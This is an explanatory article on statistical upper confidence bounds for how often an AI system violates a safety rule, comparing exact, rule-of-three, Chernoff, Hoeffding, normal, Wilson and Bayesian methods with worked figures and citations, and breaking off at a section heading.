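# Confidence levels in bounds on how often an AI system behaves unsafely

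## The violation rate and what a confidence level says about it

To test an AI system for unsafe behaviour, developers and outside evaluators run it many times, count the runs that break a safety rule, and infer from the count how often the system breaks the rule in general. A different sample of runs could give a different count, so a careful evaluator reports an upper bound on the true rate with a confidence level, such as "at most 1%, with 95% confidence". The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the theory behind such statements in the 1930s, but even people with years of statistical training still misread them.

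Suppose an evaluator samples 300 responses from a language model and finds no violations. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, calls a rate of zero "a very strong statement", because a system with that rate would never produce a violation in any number of trials. The standard calculation supports a weaker claim, an upper bound of about 1% at 95% confidence, because a system with a true rate of 1% would produce 300 clean responses in a row just under 5% of the time.

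### What the evaluator counts

A violation is an output, or a whole run, that breaks the safety rule under test. The judge is the program or person that decides whether each sampled output is a violation. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the chance that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. They allow any judge that returns a yes or a no, such as a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In one of their tests, the prompt asked for Python packages for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the judge was a list of three package names. One response warned that such hacking is illegal, then offered some packages for network tasks, starting with Scapy. It counted as a violation because Scapy was on the list, though whether it did any harm is debatable. A bound computed from these labels limits how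 often the model names a listed package, so its relevance to safety depends on the choice of list.

The evaluation distribution is the random process that produces the tested inputs and outputs. It includes how the evaluator picks prompts, the model version, any standing instructions and the sampling settings. Changing one setting can change the result. Nazeri and colleagues gave a model the same prompt at two temperatures (temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next word) and saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A bound computed at 0.7 therefore gives no assurance about the model at 1.0.

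The violation rate, p, is the probability that one draw from the evaluation distribution is a violation. It is a fixed but unknown number. The evaluator makes n draws and finds k violations; here n = 300 and k = 0. The calculation also assumes independent sampling, meaning that every draw comes from the same distribution and no draw influences another. Even if the evaluator starts each of a language model's responses in a fresh conversation, whether 300 responses count as 300 independent draws depends on which rate the evaluator wants to know.

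### One prompt, a list of prompts, or a population of prompts

"The violation rate is below 1%" can be a claim about one fixed prompt. Nazeri and colleagues study this case, where the only randomness comes from the model, which can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt. They criticize earlier work by Wu and Hilton and by Jones and colleagues for concentrating on the randomness that comes from the choice of prompt. That focus is better seen as a different target than as a mistake, and Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend their own method to distributions of prompts.

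The same sentence can also be a claim about a fixed list of prompts, where p is the average of the rates on those prompts. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) thinks this target is appropriate only when the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test with published questions. A safety counterpart would be a contract that lists each forbidden request.

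Most safety claims are about the wider population of prompts that users might send, and the tested prompts serve as a sample of it. Miller (2024) bases his treatment of model evaluations on this idea in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions in a test as drawn from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, and the evaluator wants to know the average over all of it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has given the list and population targets official names. Its publication AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), defines benchmark accuracy as performance conditioned on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. The publication discusses correct answers, but the same distinction applies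 to violation rates because a violation rate, like an accuracy, is an average of zeros and ones.

The two targets call for intervals of different width because they involve different amounts of chance. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the violation rate on prompt i, and suppose the evaluator draws n prompts at random and samples one response to each. Then

$$\text{variance of the observed rate} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \operatorname{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{n}.$$

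The term Var(p<sub>i</sub>), which Wang calls data noise, reflects which prompts were sampled. The other term, prediction noise, reflects the different responses a model can give to the same prompt. Both count for a population of prompts, but only prediction noise counts for a fixed list, because its prompts aren't chosen at random. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In Miller's example, where success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance, and sampling more answers per question does not remove that part.

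NIST's evaluation of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks shows the effect in real data. According to NIST's *New Report*, the page that introduces the publication, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The page also compares two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark on which the models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered each individual question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, they answered each question less consistently, but their performance varied less between questions. A new set of questions would therefore probably change the table score more than the fallacy score, even though the two averages are similar.

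The choice of target can matter a great deal for the 300 clean responses. The table gives 95% upper bounds for three ways of collecting the responses, assuming the evaluator drew the prompts at random from the population.

| Prompts and responses | Bound on the average rate for the tested prompts | Bound on the rate for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 300 responses | about 1% | 95% |
| 30 prompts, 10 responses each | about 1% | about 9.5% |
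| 300 prompts, 1 response each | about 1% | about 1% |

The 9.5% bound covers the worst case, in which some prompts always produce a violation and the rest never do. If 8% of the prompts in the population always produced a violation, 30 random prompts would miss all of them about 8% of the time. Putting each of the 30 to the model ten times would not lower that chance, because the evaluator would still have 30 independent observations rather than 300. Miller warns more generally that an analyst who pools all the answers as if they were separate draws breaks the assumption of independence.

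The opposite extreme is a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If it gives a clean reply to each of 300 listed prompts, its violation rate on the list is exactly zero, and the 1% bound in the table is higher than necessary. The rate for the population is still uncertain, with a bound of about 1%.

### The guarantee and its two probabilities

Let U stand for the upper confidence bound, the number that the evaluator computes from the sample. Let δ, the confidence parameter, be the largest probability of a false bound that the evaluator will tolerate. The guarantee is

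$$\Pr(U \ge p) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every possible value of } p.$$

The probability on the left is over random draws of the sample. The value of p is fixed, but U depends on which responses are sampled, so it is random until the sample is drawn. For any value of p, the procedure produces a U at or above p with probability at least 1−δ. Coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which the bound holds, and the confidence level, 1−δ, is the minimum coverage that the method guarantees.

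Scholz notes that a confidence bound of this kind involves "two probabilities within the same confidence statement". The first, p, concerns future operation under the same conditions. The second is the chance that the data already collected were misleading. He adds that the user never learns whether a particular bound is wrong.

A safety requirement limits both the violation rate and the risk δ that the bound on that rate is false. The target rate, ε, is the largest violation rate that the evaluator will accept, and a system passes if its upper bound, U, is no larger than ε. If ε is 1%, a system that passes with a true bound may still produce 10,000 violations in a million responses. The risk of a violation recurs with every response, but the risk δ, here 5%, arises only once, when the evaluator draws the sample. If the sample was lucky enough to contain too few violations, the bound is false.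 Otherwise it is true, and running the system for longer doesn't change which.

"99% safe with 95% confidence" and "95% safe with 99% confidence" are therefore different claims. The first allows the system to violate the rule in up to one response in 100, and the method to give a false bound in up to one evaluation in 20. The second allows violations in up to one response in 20, but false bounds in at most one evaluation in 100. A system with a true violation rate of 3% is 95% safe but not 99% safe. The first claim also requires about 300 responses without a violation, while the second requires only 90.

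A higher confidence level does not make a system safer. If the evaluator with 300 clean responses raises the confidence level from 95% to 99%, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.5%, even though the data and the model stay the same. For some decisions, an evaluator can combine ε and δ into a single risk figure, but only with a further argument about what happens when the bound is false.

### Common readings of the 1% bound

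The 95% in the running case describes how likely the method was, before the data came in, to produce a true bound. The guarantee does not imply a 95% probability that this system violates the rule less than 1% of the time, though that is the most tempting way to read it. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) call the mistake of applying the method's probability to a particular bound the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. They quote Neyman, who asked whether the probability still applies once the sample is drawn and replied that the answer is "obviously in the negative".

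A 95% confidence level describes how often a procedure gives a true bound, which can differ from how strongly anyone should believe a particular bound. Suppose an evaluator rolls a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 1, they report that the violation rate is at most 0%; otherwise, they report that it is at most 100%. For any system that ever violates the rule, this bound is true in exactly 95% of repetitions, so it is a valid 95% bound. But for such a system, "at most 0%" is certainly false and "at most 100%" is certainly true, so neither report deserves 95% belief.

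Even when a sensible bound uses the data, its confidence level can differ from the chance that the bound is true. An assessor might test 1,000 systems with 300 responses each, where 990 systems have a violation rate of 1.5%, which is unsafe by a 1% standard, and the other ten have a rate of 0.1%. An unsafe system has about a 1.1% chance of producing no violations in 300 responses, so about eleven of the 990 will produce none. A safe system has about a 74% chance, so about seven of the ten will produce none. Each of these roughly 18 systems gets the same bound of 1% at 95% confidence, but about six in ten of those bounds are false.

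The guarantee still holds, since about 989 of the assessor's 1,000 bounds are true, which is more than 95%. The false bounds are all among the clean results. With 300 responses, the smallest bound the method can produce is 0.99%, so the bound cannot be false for a system whose violation rate is lower than that. Only the unsafe systems can therefore have false bounds, and in this example they have them exactly when their results are clean.

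If the mix is reversed, with 990 safe systems and ten unsafe ones, more than 730 systems come out clean, and only about one clean result in 7,000 carries a false bound. An evaluator who sees a single clean sample of 300 responses cannot tell from it which mix the system came from, yet the bound is probably false under the first mix and almost certainly true under the second. If every system the evaluator tested were unsafe, every clean result would carry a false bound. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misreadings by Greenland and colleagues (2016), makes the same point about significance tests, noting that when the hypothesis is true, a researcher who rejects it has a 100% chance of being in error, not 5%.

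The evaluator does know that either the violation rate is below about 1%, or the sample was a lucky one that had less than a one in 20 chance of occurring. When Neyman first presented the theory, the statistician Bowley wondered aloud whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". He said that weighing the alternatives requires judging beforehand how likely the various rates are, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. Neyman, however, was offering a rule of behaviour, under which someone who always acts as if the bound were true will be wrong no more than 5% of the time over many uses. Such a rule is useful to a regulator who sees many systems, but the example of the imagined assessor shows its limit. It caps the share of false bounds among all the evaluations, not among the systems that pass.

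Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed how people with scientific or professional training interpret such figures. About a dozen of their 55 studies, with more than 5,700 participants, dealt with confidence intervals. In the best known, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. More experienced participants did no better. One of the six was that we can be "95% confident" that the true mean lies inside the reported interval, a wording many textbooks would accept. The correct wording is still disputed. García-Pérez and a co-author proposed that it is correct to say the claim "is true with probability 0.95", but Lytsy and colleagues side with the critics who reject this. In a safety report, the exact wording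 probably matters less than whether readers take the confidence level to be a probability about the particular system.

The bound limits the underlying violation rate, not a future count of violations. Some people also read a 1% bound as a forecast that the next 300 responses will contain at most three violations, which *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) identifies as an incorrect extension of the method. If p were exactly 1%, the next 300 responses would contain more than three violations about 35% of the time.

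U is an upper bound on p, not an estimate of it. Evaluators who want a single cautious figure sometimes assume that the 301st response would have been the first violation, which gives a rate of one in 301, or 0.33%. Scholz considers this a reasonable enough estimate, but as an upper bound it carries only about 63% confidence.

### Credible bounds and the need for a prior

Bayesian statistics does provide the probability that most readers want. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p is before the test, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. A 95% credible bound is the value that p stays below with 95% posterior probability. The imagined assessor could calculate the posterior exactly because the mix of systems was known. For a clean system, the probability of a rate below 1% is about 41%.

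When the mix is unknown, analysts often use a beta distribution as the prior. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* violations in *a* + *b* draws, and after *k* violations in *n* draws the posterior is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method for small evaluations of language models, with the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 300 responses with no violations, the posterior is Beta(1, 301) and the 95% credible upper bound on the violation rate is 0.99%.

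This matches the confidence bound to two decimal places, but the agreement depends on the prior. Tuyl and colleagues found that only some of the common "non-informative" priors agree with the confidence bound when no events are observed. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives about 0.64% on the same 300 responses.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give a medical example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The 95% confidence bound on the reaction rate is 1.8%, and a uniform prior gives almost the same bound. Other supposedly neutral priors give bounds ranging down to nearly zero. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. An analyst who expects about the same rate from the new agent, and assigns 95% probability to a rate below 0.75%,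 gets a credible bound of 0.11% from the same data, lower than the confidence bound by a factor of 16.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that the analyst should use what is known and state it openly. They have a good case against the uniform prior, which puts half its probability on rates above 50%. Hardly anyone believes that of a drug on the market or a chatbot that has been through safety training. Their own remedy is harder to apply to AI. The contrast agent had a predecessor with a long record. A new model has predecessors too, but it may differ from them in the very ways that worry the evaluator, and a developer and a regulator could bring very different priors to the same 300 responses. The confidence bound avoids that disagreement because it needs no prior, but it doesn't give the probability that this system's violation rate is below the bound. An evaluator who reports a credible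 bound should report the prior with it, because the bound can depend heavily on the prior when the sample contains no violations.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The 1% figure is a one-sided bound. It limits p only from above, so the whole 5% of tolerated error goes to the case where p is higher than U. A two-sided interval usually combines an upper and a lower bound and allows each an error of δ/2. Scholz describes this construction, and Nazeri and colleagues use it. For 300 clean responses at 95% confidence, the interval runs from 0 to 1.22%, and its upper end equals the one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence.

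Safety claims usually need the one-sided bound, because they concern only whether the violation rate is low enough. Overstating the rate may delay the developer and require more testing, but it does not let an unsafe system through. Greenland and colleagues call for a one-sided test in a similar case from medicine, where the question is whether a new drug is at least as good as the standard one. They also ask researchers to say when and why they use a one-sided test, since readers assume by default that tests are two-sided.

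A lower bound is useful when the evaluator wants to show that a system is unsafe, for instance to justify withdrawing it. If the sample contains no violations, the lower bound from this method is zero, however many responses the evaluator collects.

Software can make the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided interval without the evaluator noticing. The short program that Bowyer and colleagues print for the exact interval calls a standard Python library whose default is two-sided, so an evaluator who enters 0 violations in 300 trials gets an upper bound of 1.22%. The one-sided formula gives 0.99%. Evaluators will report either result with "95% confidence", but if ε is 1%, the system passes only with the one-sided formula.

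## Formulas that turn test results into an upper bound

After counting k violations in n samples and choosing a confidence parameter δ, an evaluator still has to pick a formula for the upper bound, U. The choice matters most when violations are rare. For 1,000 responses with no violations, the formulas covered here give 95% bounds ranging from 0% to 3.9%. All of them assume independent sampling. Some guarantee that the bound is false with probability at most δ, whatever the true rate. Others meet that limit only approximately, either on average or when violations are common.

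### No violations: the exact bound and the rule of three

A system with violation rate p gets through one draw without a violation with probability 1 − p. Because the draws are independent, it gets through all n of them with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This probability falls as p rises, and the bound is the rate at which it has fallen to δ:

$$(1-U)^n = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U = 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

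For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, U is 0.299%. If the system's true rate of unsafe behavior is above 0.299%, there is less than a 5% chance that all 1,000 tests show no unsafe behavior and lead to this false bound.

No fixed formula can give a lower figure for a clean sample and keep the guarantee. Suppose a method gave an upper bound of 0.25% after 1,000 clean responses. A system with a true rate of 0.26% would produce a clean sample about 7% of the time, and the bound would be false each time.

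The formula also works for a fixed list of prompts with different violation rates. The chance of seeing no violations is then the product of each prompt's chance of producing none, which is at most (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the average violation rate. U is therefore still an upper bound on that average.

To get a version that needs no calculator, take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln(1 − U) = ln δ, and for small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so

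$$U \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

At δ = 0.05, the numerator of ln(1/δ)/n is ln 20, or about 2.996. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n samples with no violations, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives the formula from the fact that (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> is never larger than e<sup>−pn</sup>, so it never gives a value below the exact bound. The same formula gives 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 13.8/n at δ = 10⁻⁶. Because the formula depends on δ only through its logarithm, the number of samples needed for a given bound grows slowly as the confidence level rises.

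The rule goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Winkler and colleagues list some of its examples, including a surgeon with a perfect record so far, a vaccine trial with no major side effects and an airline that has never had a fatality. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) introduced the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They recommend using it for series of more than 30 patients.

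The rule of three is too pessimistic with very small samples. Scholz imagines an airline that has inspected five of its 200 aircraft for corrosion and found none. The rule gives an upper bound of 60% on the share of aircraft with corrosion, while the exact formula gives 45%.

### Some violations: the Clopper–Pearson bound

In 1934 Clopper and Pearson published a method that covers any number of violations. U is now the rate at which a system would have probability δ of producing k violations or fewer:

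$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

Each term in the sum is the probability of exactly i violations in n draws. When k = 0, only the first term remains and the equation becomes the zero-violation formula. For other values of k, solving it requires a computer but only a single command. Scholz shows that a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k has 1 − δ of its probability below U, and that Excel returns U from BETAINV(1−δ, k+1, n−k).

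If a test finds three violations in 1,000 samples, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 0.77%. At that rate, a system would produce no violations in 0.04% of such tests, exactly one in 0.33%, exactly two in 1.29% and exactly three in 3.34%, which add up to a 5% chance of three or fewer.

Scholz derives the guarantee from hypothesis tests. The evaluator tests every candidate rate and rejects it if, at that rate, the probability of seeing the observed number of violations or fewer would be δ or less. U is the upper end of the range of rates that are not rejected. The test rejects the true rate with probability at most δ, so U falls below the true rate with probability at most δ.

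Each violation raises the bound by more than 1/n, where n is the number of tests. For large n, the 3 in the rule of three (3/n) becomes about 4.7 for one violation, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Three violations in 1,000 tests therefore give a bound of about 0.78%. Adding the rule of three's 0.3% to the observed rate of 0.3% would give only 0.6%, which is too low.

Scholz also applies the method to the Space Shuttle. Eight large studs held its boosters to the launch platform, and in 114 launches, 25 of the 912 studs failed to fall away cleanly. The observed failure rate is 2.7%, and the 95% upper bound is 3.8%.

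### Why the exact bound is true more often than stated

The number of violations is a whole number from 0 to n, so for a given n and δ the Clopper–Pearson method can give only n + 1 different bounds. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the lowest two are 0.30%, for a sample with no violations, and 0.47%, for a sample with one. If the true rate is just above 0.30%, the bound is false only when the sample has no violations. This happens just under 5% of the time, so coverage is just over 95%. As the true rate rises, such samples become rarer, and coverage climbs to about 99.1% at a rate just below 0.47%. Just above 0.47%, a sample with one violation also gives a false bound, and coverage drops back to about 95%. A plot of coverage against the true rate is therefore a sawtooth whose lowest points are at 95%.

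Scholz simulated this with 1,000 samples of size 100 at each of several true rates. The smallest possible bound for that sample size is 2.95%, so none of the bounds was false at a true rate of 2.9%. At a true rate of 3.0%, the share of false bounds was 3.8%, close to the 4.8% that theory predicts. The share fell to 1.7% at a true rate of 4.0% and to 0.9% at 4.3%.

Statisticians call a method conservative if its coverage is usually higher than its stated confidence level. An evaluator can't use the extra coverage to justify a smaller upper bound, because the amount of extra coverage rises and falls with the true rate, which is unknown.

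### Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds

Papers on machine learning theory often use looser formulas that are easier to handle in a proof. Langford derives two of them from the exact bound. Let X be the number of violations. For any positive number t, the quantity e<sup>−tX</sup> is large when X is small. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. It follows that

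$$\Pr(X\le k)\;\le\; e^{tk}\left(p\,e^{-t}+1-p\right)^{n}.$$

This holds for every t, so one can choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. The result is the relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound:

$$\Pr(X\le k)\le e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

where p̂ = k/n is the observed rate and is below p. The relative entropy, KL, measures how far the observed rate is from the candidate rate. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives an equation for U:

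$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,U)=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

After a clean sample this is the same as the exact formula. After three violations in 1,000 it gives 0.94% instead of 0.77%.

The relative entropy is at least 2(p − q)². Replacing it with this simpler expression produces the Hoeffding bound:

$$U=\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound is valid at every sample size and for any independent scores between 0 and 1. Unlike the exact binomial bound, an evaluator can use it when the judge grades how harmful each response is instead of labelling it a violation or not.

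The drawback of Hoeffding's method is that it adds the same margin to p̂ whatever the observed rate. A count of violations varies most from sample to sample when the true rate is 50%, and the margin is wide enough for that case. The method loses little when the rate is near 50%. In Langford's example, a weather forecaster is wrong on 38 days out of 100, and the 90% interval for the error rate is 26% to 50% by Hoeffding's method and 30% to 47% by the exact one. After 1,000 clean samples, however, Hoeffding's upper bound is 3.87%, 13 times the exact bound. The ratio grows with more clean samples, because Hoeffding's margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the exact bound in proportion to 1/n.

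Langford offers a compromise for use without a computer: p̂ + √(2p̂ ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, it gives 0.60% for the clean sample and 1.32% for the sample with three violations. Both bounds are too high, but they are far closer than Hoeffding's.

### The normal approximation and the Wilson interval

The most familiar formula comes from the central limit theorem, which implies that in large samples the observed rate is roughly normally distributed around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The evaluator does not know p and puts the observed rate in its place:

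$$U=\hat p+z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The formula depends on δ through z, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 0.05, z is 1.645, and for δ = 10⁻⁶ it is 4.75. The two-sided 95% interval uses ±1.96.

If the sample contains no violations, p̂ is zero, so the square root and U are too. An evaluator who trusted the formula would conclude, at any confidence level, that the system never violates the rule. Scholz points out that the method's minimum coverage is zero, because when the true rate is positive but close enough to zero, almost every sample contains no violations and almost every bound is false. Clinical researchers face the same problem. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), the common approximate methods can't be applied when a study finds no adverse events, and such studies often give no interval.

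The approximation is also poor when there are a few violations. For three in 1,000 it gives a 95% bound of 0.58%, but a system with that rate would produce three or fewer violations about 16% of the time, not 5%. The error is far worse at δ = 10⁻⁶, where the formula gives 1.12%. A system with that rate would produce three or fewer violations about 0.4% of the time, which is 4,000 times the stated risk. It takes much more data for the normal curve to fit the extreme tail of the distribution than to roughly fit the middle, and a bound with a very small δ depends entirely on the tail.

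Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that larger samples do not reliably improve the coverage of the two-sided 95% interval. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at n = 591, then falls to 79.2% at n = 592, because an interval based on exactly one violation now stops just short of 0.5%. About 15% of samples contain exactly one violation, and all of them now produce an interval that lies below the true rate. This error is dangerous in a safety claim because it understates how often the system behaves unsafely.

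Textbooks try to prevent such failures by setting a minimum for the expected number of events, usually five or ten. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still be as low as 87.5% in large samples with a minimum of five, and 92.6% with a minimum of ten. The normal formula does become more accurate with more violations. For the 25 stuck studs on the Space Shuttle, it gives an upper bound of 3.6%, compared with the exact bound of 3.8%.

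Edwin Wilson proposed a better approximation in 1927. He kept the normal curve but calculated the standard deviation from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. U is then the solution of U − p̂ = z√(U(1 − U)/n), which is

$$U=\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}+z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

When none of the n responses is unsafe, Wilson's upper bound is z²/(n + z²), which is never zero. For 1,000 safe responses, the one-sided 95% bound is 0.27%, slightly below the exact 0.30%, so its actual confidence level is about 93.3%. For the same sample at δ = 10⁻⁶, Wilson's bound is 2.21%, well above the exact 1.37%.

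### The Beta posterior

For a credible bound, δ is the posterior probability that the true rate lies above U. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, while the Clopper–Pearson bound uses k + 1 and n − k. The credible bound therefore equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for n + 1 samples with the same number of violations. With no violations and δ = 0.05, it is about 3/(n + 1), a variant of the rule of three that Winkler and colleagues trace to Jovanovic and Levy.

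The uniform prior acts like one extra clean sample, which makes no practical difference among 1,000 real samples but does among three. After three clean samples, the uniform prior gives a 95% bound of 53%, while the exact method gives 63%. Treated as a confidence bound, the 53% figure has an actual confidence level of only 89%.

The Jeffreys prior falls further short of its stated confidence level. For 1,000 clean samples, its 95% bound is about 0.19%, which has an actual confidence level of about 85%. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys interval for general use with small samples, but they noticed that its upper end is too low when there are no events. Their modified version uses the exact value in that case.

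### The formulas compared

The table gives one-sided upper bounds for 1,000 samples. The last column shows whether each method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − δ for every possible violation rate.

| Method | k = 0, δ = 0.05 | k = 0, δ = 10⁻⁶ | k = 3, δ = 0.05 | k = 3, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0.30% | 1.37% | 0.77% | 2.12% | yes |
| Relative entropy (Chernoff) | 0.30% | 1.37% | 0.94% | 2.27% | yes |
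| Hoeffding | 3.87% | 8.31% | 4.17% | 8.61% | yes |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0% | 0.58% | 1.12% | no |
| Wilson | 0.27% | 2.21% | 0.75% | 2.76% | no |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.30% | 1.37% | 0.77% | 2.11% | no, but very close |

At δ = 10⁻⁶, the normal bound for a system with three violations is lower than the exact bound for a system with none. A developer who chose the formula after seeing the data could make the system with three violations look safer than the one with none.

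Hoeffding's bound, by contrast, is so loose that no system can meet a 1% target rate with 1,000 samples, even with no violations in the test. When a system fails under this bound, an evaluator should check whether it violated the rule or the formula was just too loose for the sample size.

### Error bars for language model evaluations

Researchers who evaluate language models have argued over the same formulas, mostly for measuring accuracy. In 2024 Miller proposed publishing every score with a standard error based on the central limit theorem. For right-or-wrong answers, this standard error is the square root in the normal formula, and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In one of his invented examples, a model scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the interval runs from about 64.1% to 66.9%. Miller argues that the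 theorem applies whenever scores have finite variance and there are many questions. It clearly applies in his example, because the model gets more than 1,700 questions wrong.

Bowyer and colleagues replied that many evaluations are now much smaller than that because good questions for advanced models are expensive to write. Their examples include a mathematics contest with 15 problems and a set of 75 machine learning competitions. They accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But on a real 20-question test of tool use, they found that some normal intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width.

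To measure how often the intervals fail, they ran simulations in which they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 artificial evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). That made 80,000 evaluations, and they repeated the exercise five times. For each evaluation they computed several kinds of two-sided interval at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each kind contained the true rate.

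Besides the normal interval, they tested the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and the bootstrap. The bootstrap redraws the observed results at random many times and takes the spread of the resulting averages as the interval. When a sample contains no violations, neither do the redrawn samples, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the normal interval.

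The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than stated. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level at every sample size, and the Clopper–Pearson interval contained the true rate more often than stated.

The 92.5% figure is probably not a quirk of the simulation. In *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, Agresti and Coull (1998) had calculated the average coverage directly, also for rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. For the normal interval, they got 92.2% at n = 100 and 64.1% at n = 5.

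Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for general use and advise against Clopper–Pearson intervals because they are wider than necessary. Wilson and Bayesian intervals take a line or two of code and do as well as the normal interval in large samples, so users don't have to decide when a sample is large enough to use it. The argument for preferring Wilson to Clopper–Pearson comes from Agresti and Coull, who think most users take "95% confidence" to describe how a method performs on average over many problems. By that standard, Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate too often, averaging 99.0% at n = 5 and 96.5% at n = 100, compared with 95.5% and 95.1% for Wilson intervals.

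### Average coverage or a guarantee

This is good advice for an accuracy score but weaker advice for a safety bound. The average is over rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only about one in 100 of those is below 1%, where most safety claims lie. In that range the normal interval does far worse than 92.5%. At a true violation rate of 0.5%, about 61% of samples of 100 contain no violations, and each of those gives an interval from zero to zero, which excludes the true rate.

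The uniform distribution also favours the Bayesian interval. A credible interval has exactly its stated coverage, on average, when the true rates come from the same distribution as the analyst's prior, and Bowyer and colleagues used a uniform distribution for both in their main simulations. They also tested other distributions of rates and report that the Bayesian intervals still generally covered at least as well as the normal ones, but that is a weak standard for a safety guarantee.

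The two-sided Wilson interval has low coverage at some true rates near zero, but this is harmless for an upper bound. Agresti and Coull found that for n = 100, the coverage of the 95% interval falls to 83.8% at a true rate of about 0.2%. The failures occur when a sample contains a violation and the whole interval lies above the true rate. An evaluator who reports only the upper end would overstate the risk in those cases. The more relevant shortfall is in the one-sided bound after a clean sample, where the actual confidence is about 93%.

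Statisticians debated this long before language models. Brown and colleagues called the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advised against it unless the user insists on coverage of at least 1 − δ at every true rate. In a comment published with their paper, George Casella objected that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". In another comment, Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta disagreed that too much coverage is as bad as too little. They also pointed to newer exact intervals whose coverage never falls below 95% and which are narrower than Clopper–Pearson. With samples of 25 and rates under 10%, these intervals were also shorter on average than Wilson's.

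Scholz finds average coverage unappealing for bounding risks. A system under test has one violation rate, and if the method under-covers at that rate, good coverage at other rates doesn't help.

The criticism that Clopper–Pearson is too conservative is also weaker for a one-sided bound. Near zero, much of the two-sided interval's conservatism comes from reserving half of δ for errors at the lower end, which almost never occur there. A one-sided bound uses all of δ for the upper end. At 95% confidence and 1,000 samples, with either no violations or three, switching from the exact bound to Wilson's would lower the reported figure by about 0.03 percentage points and give up the guarantee.

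## How many samples a higher confidence level costs

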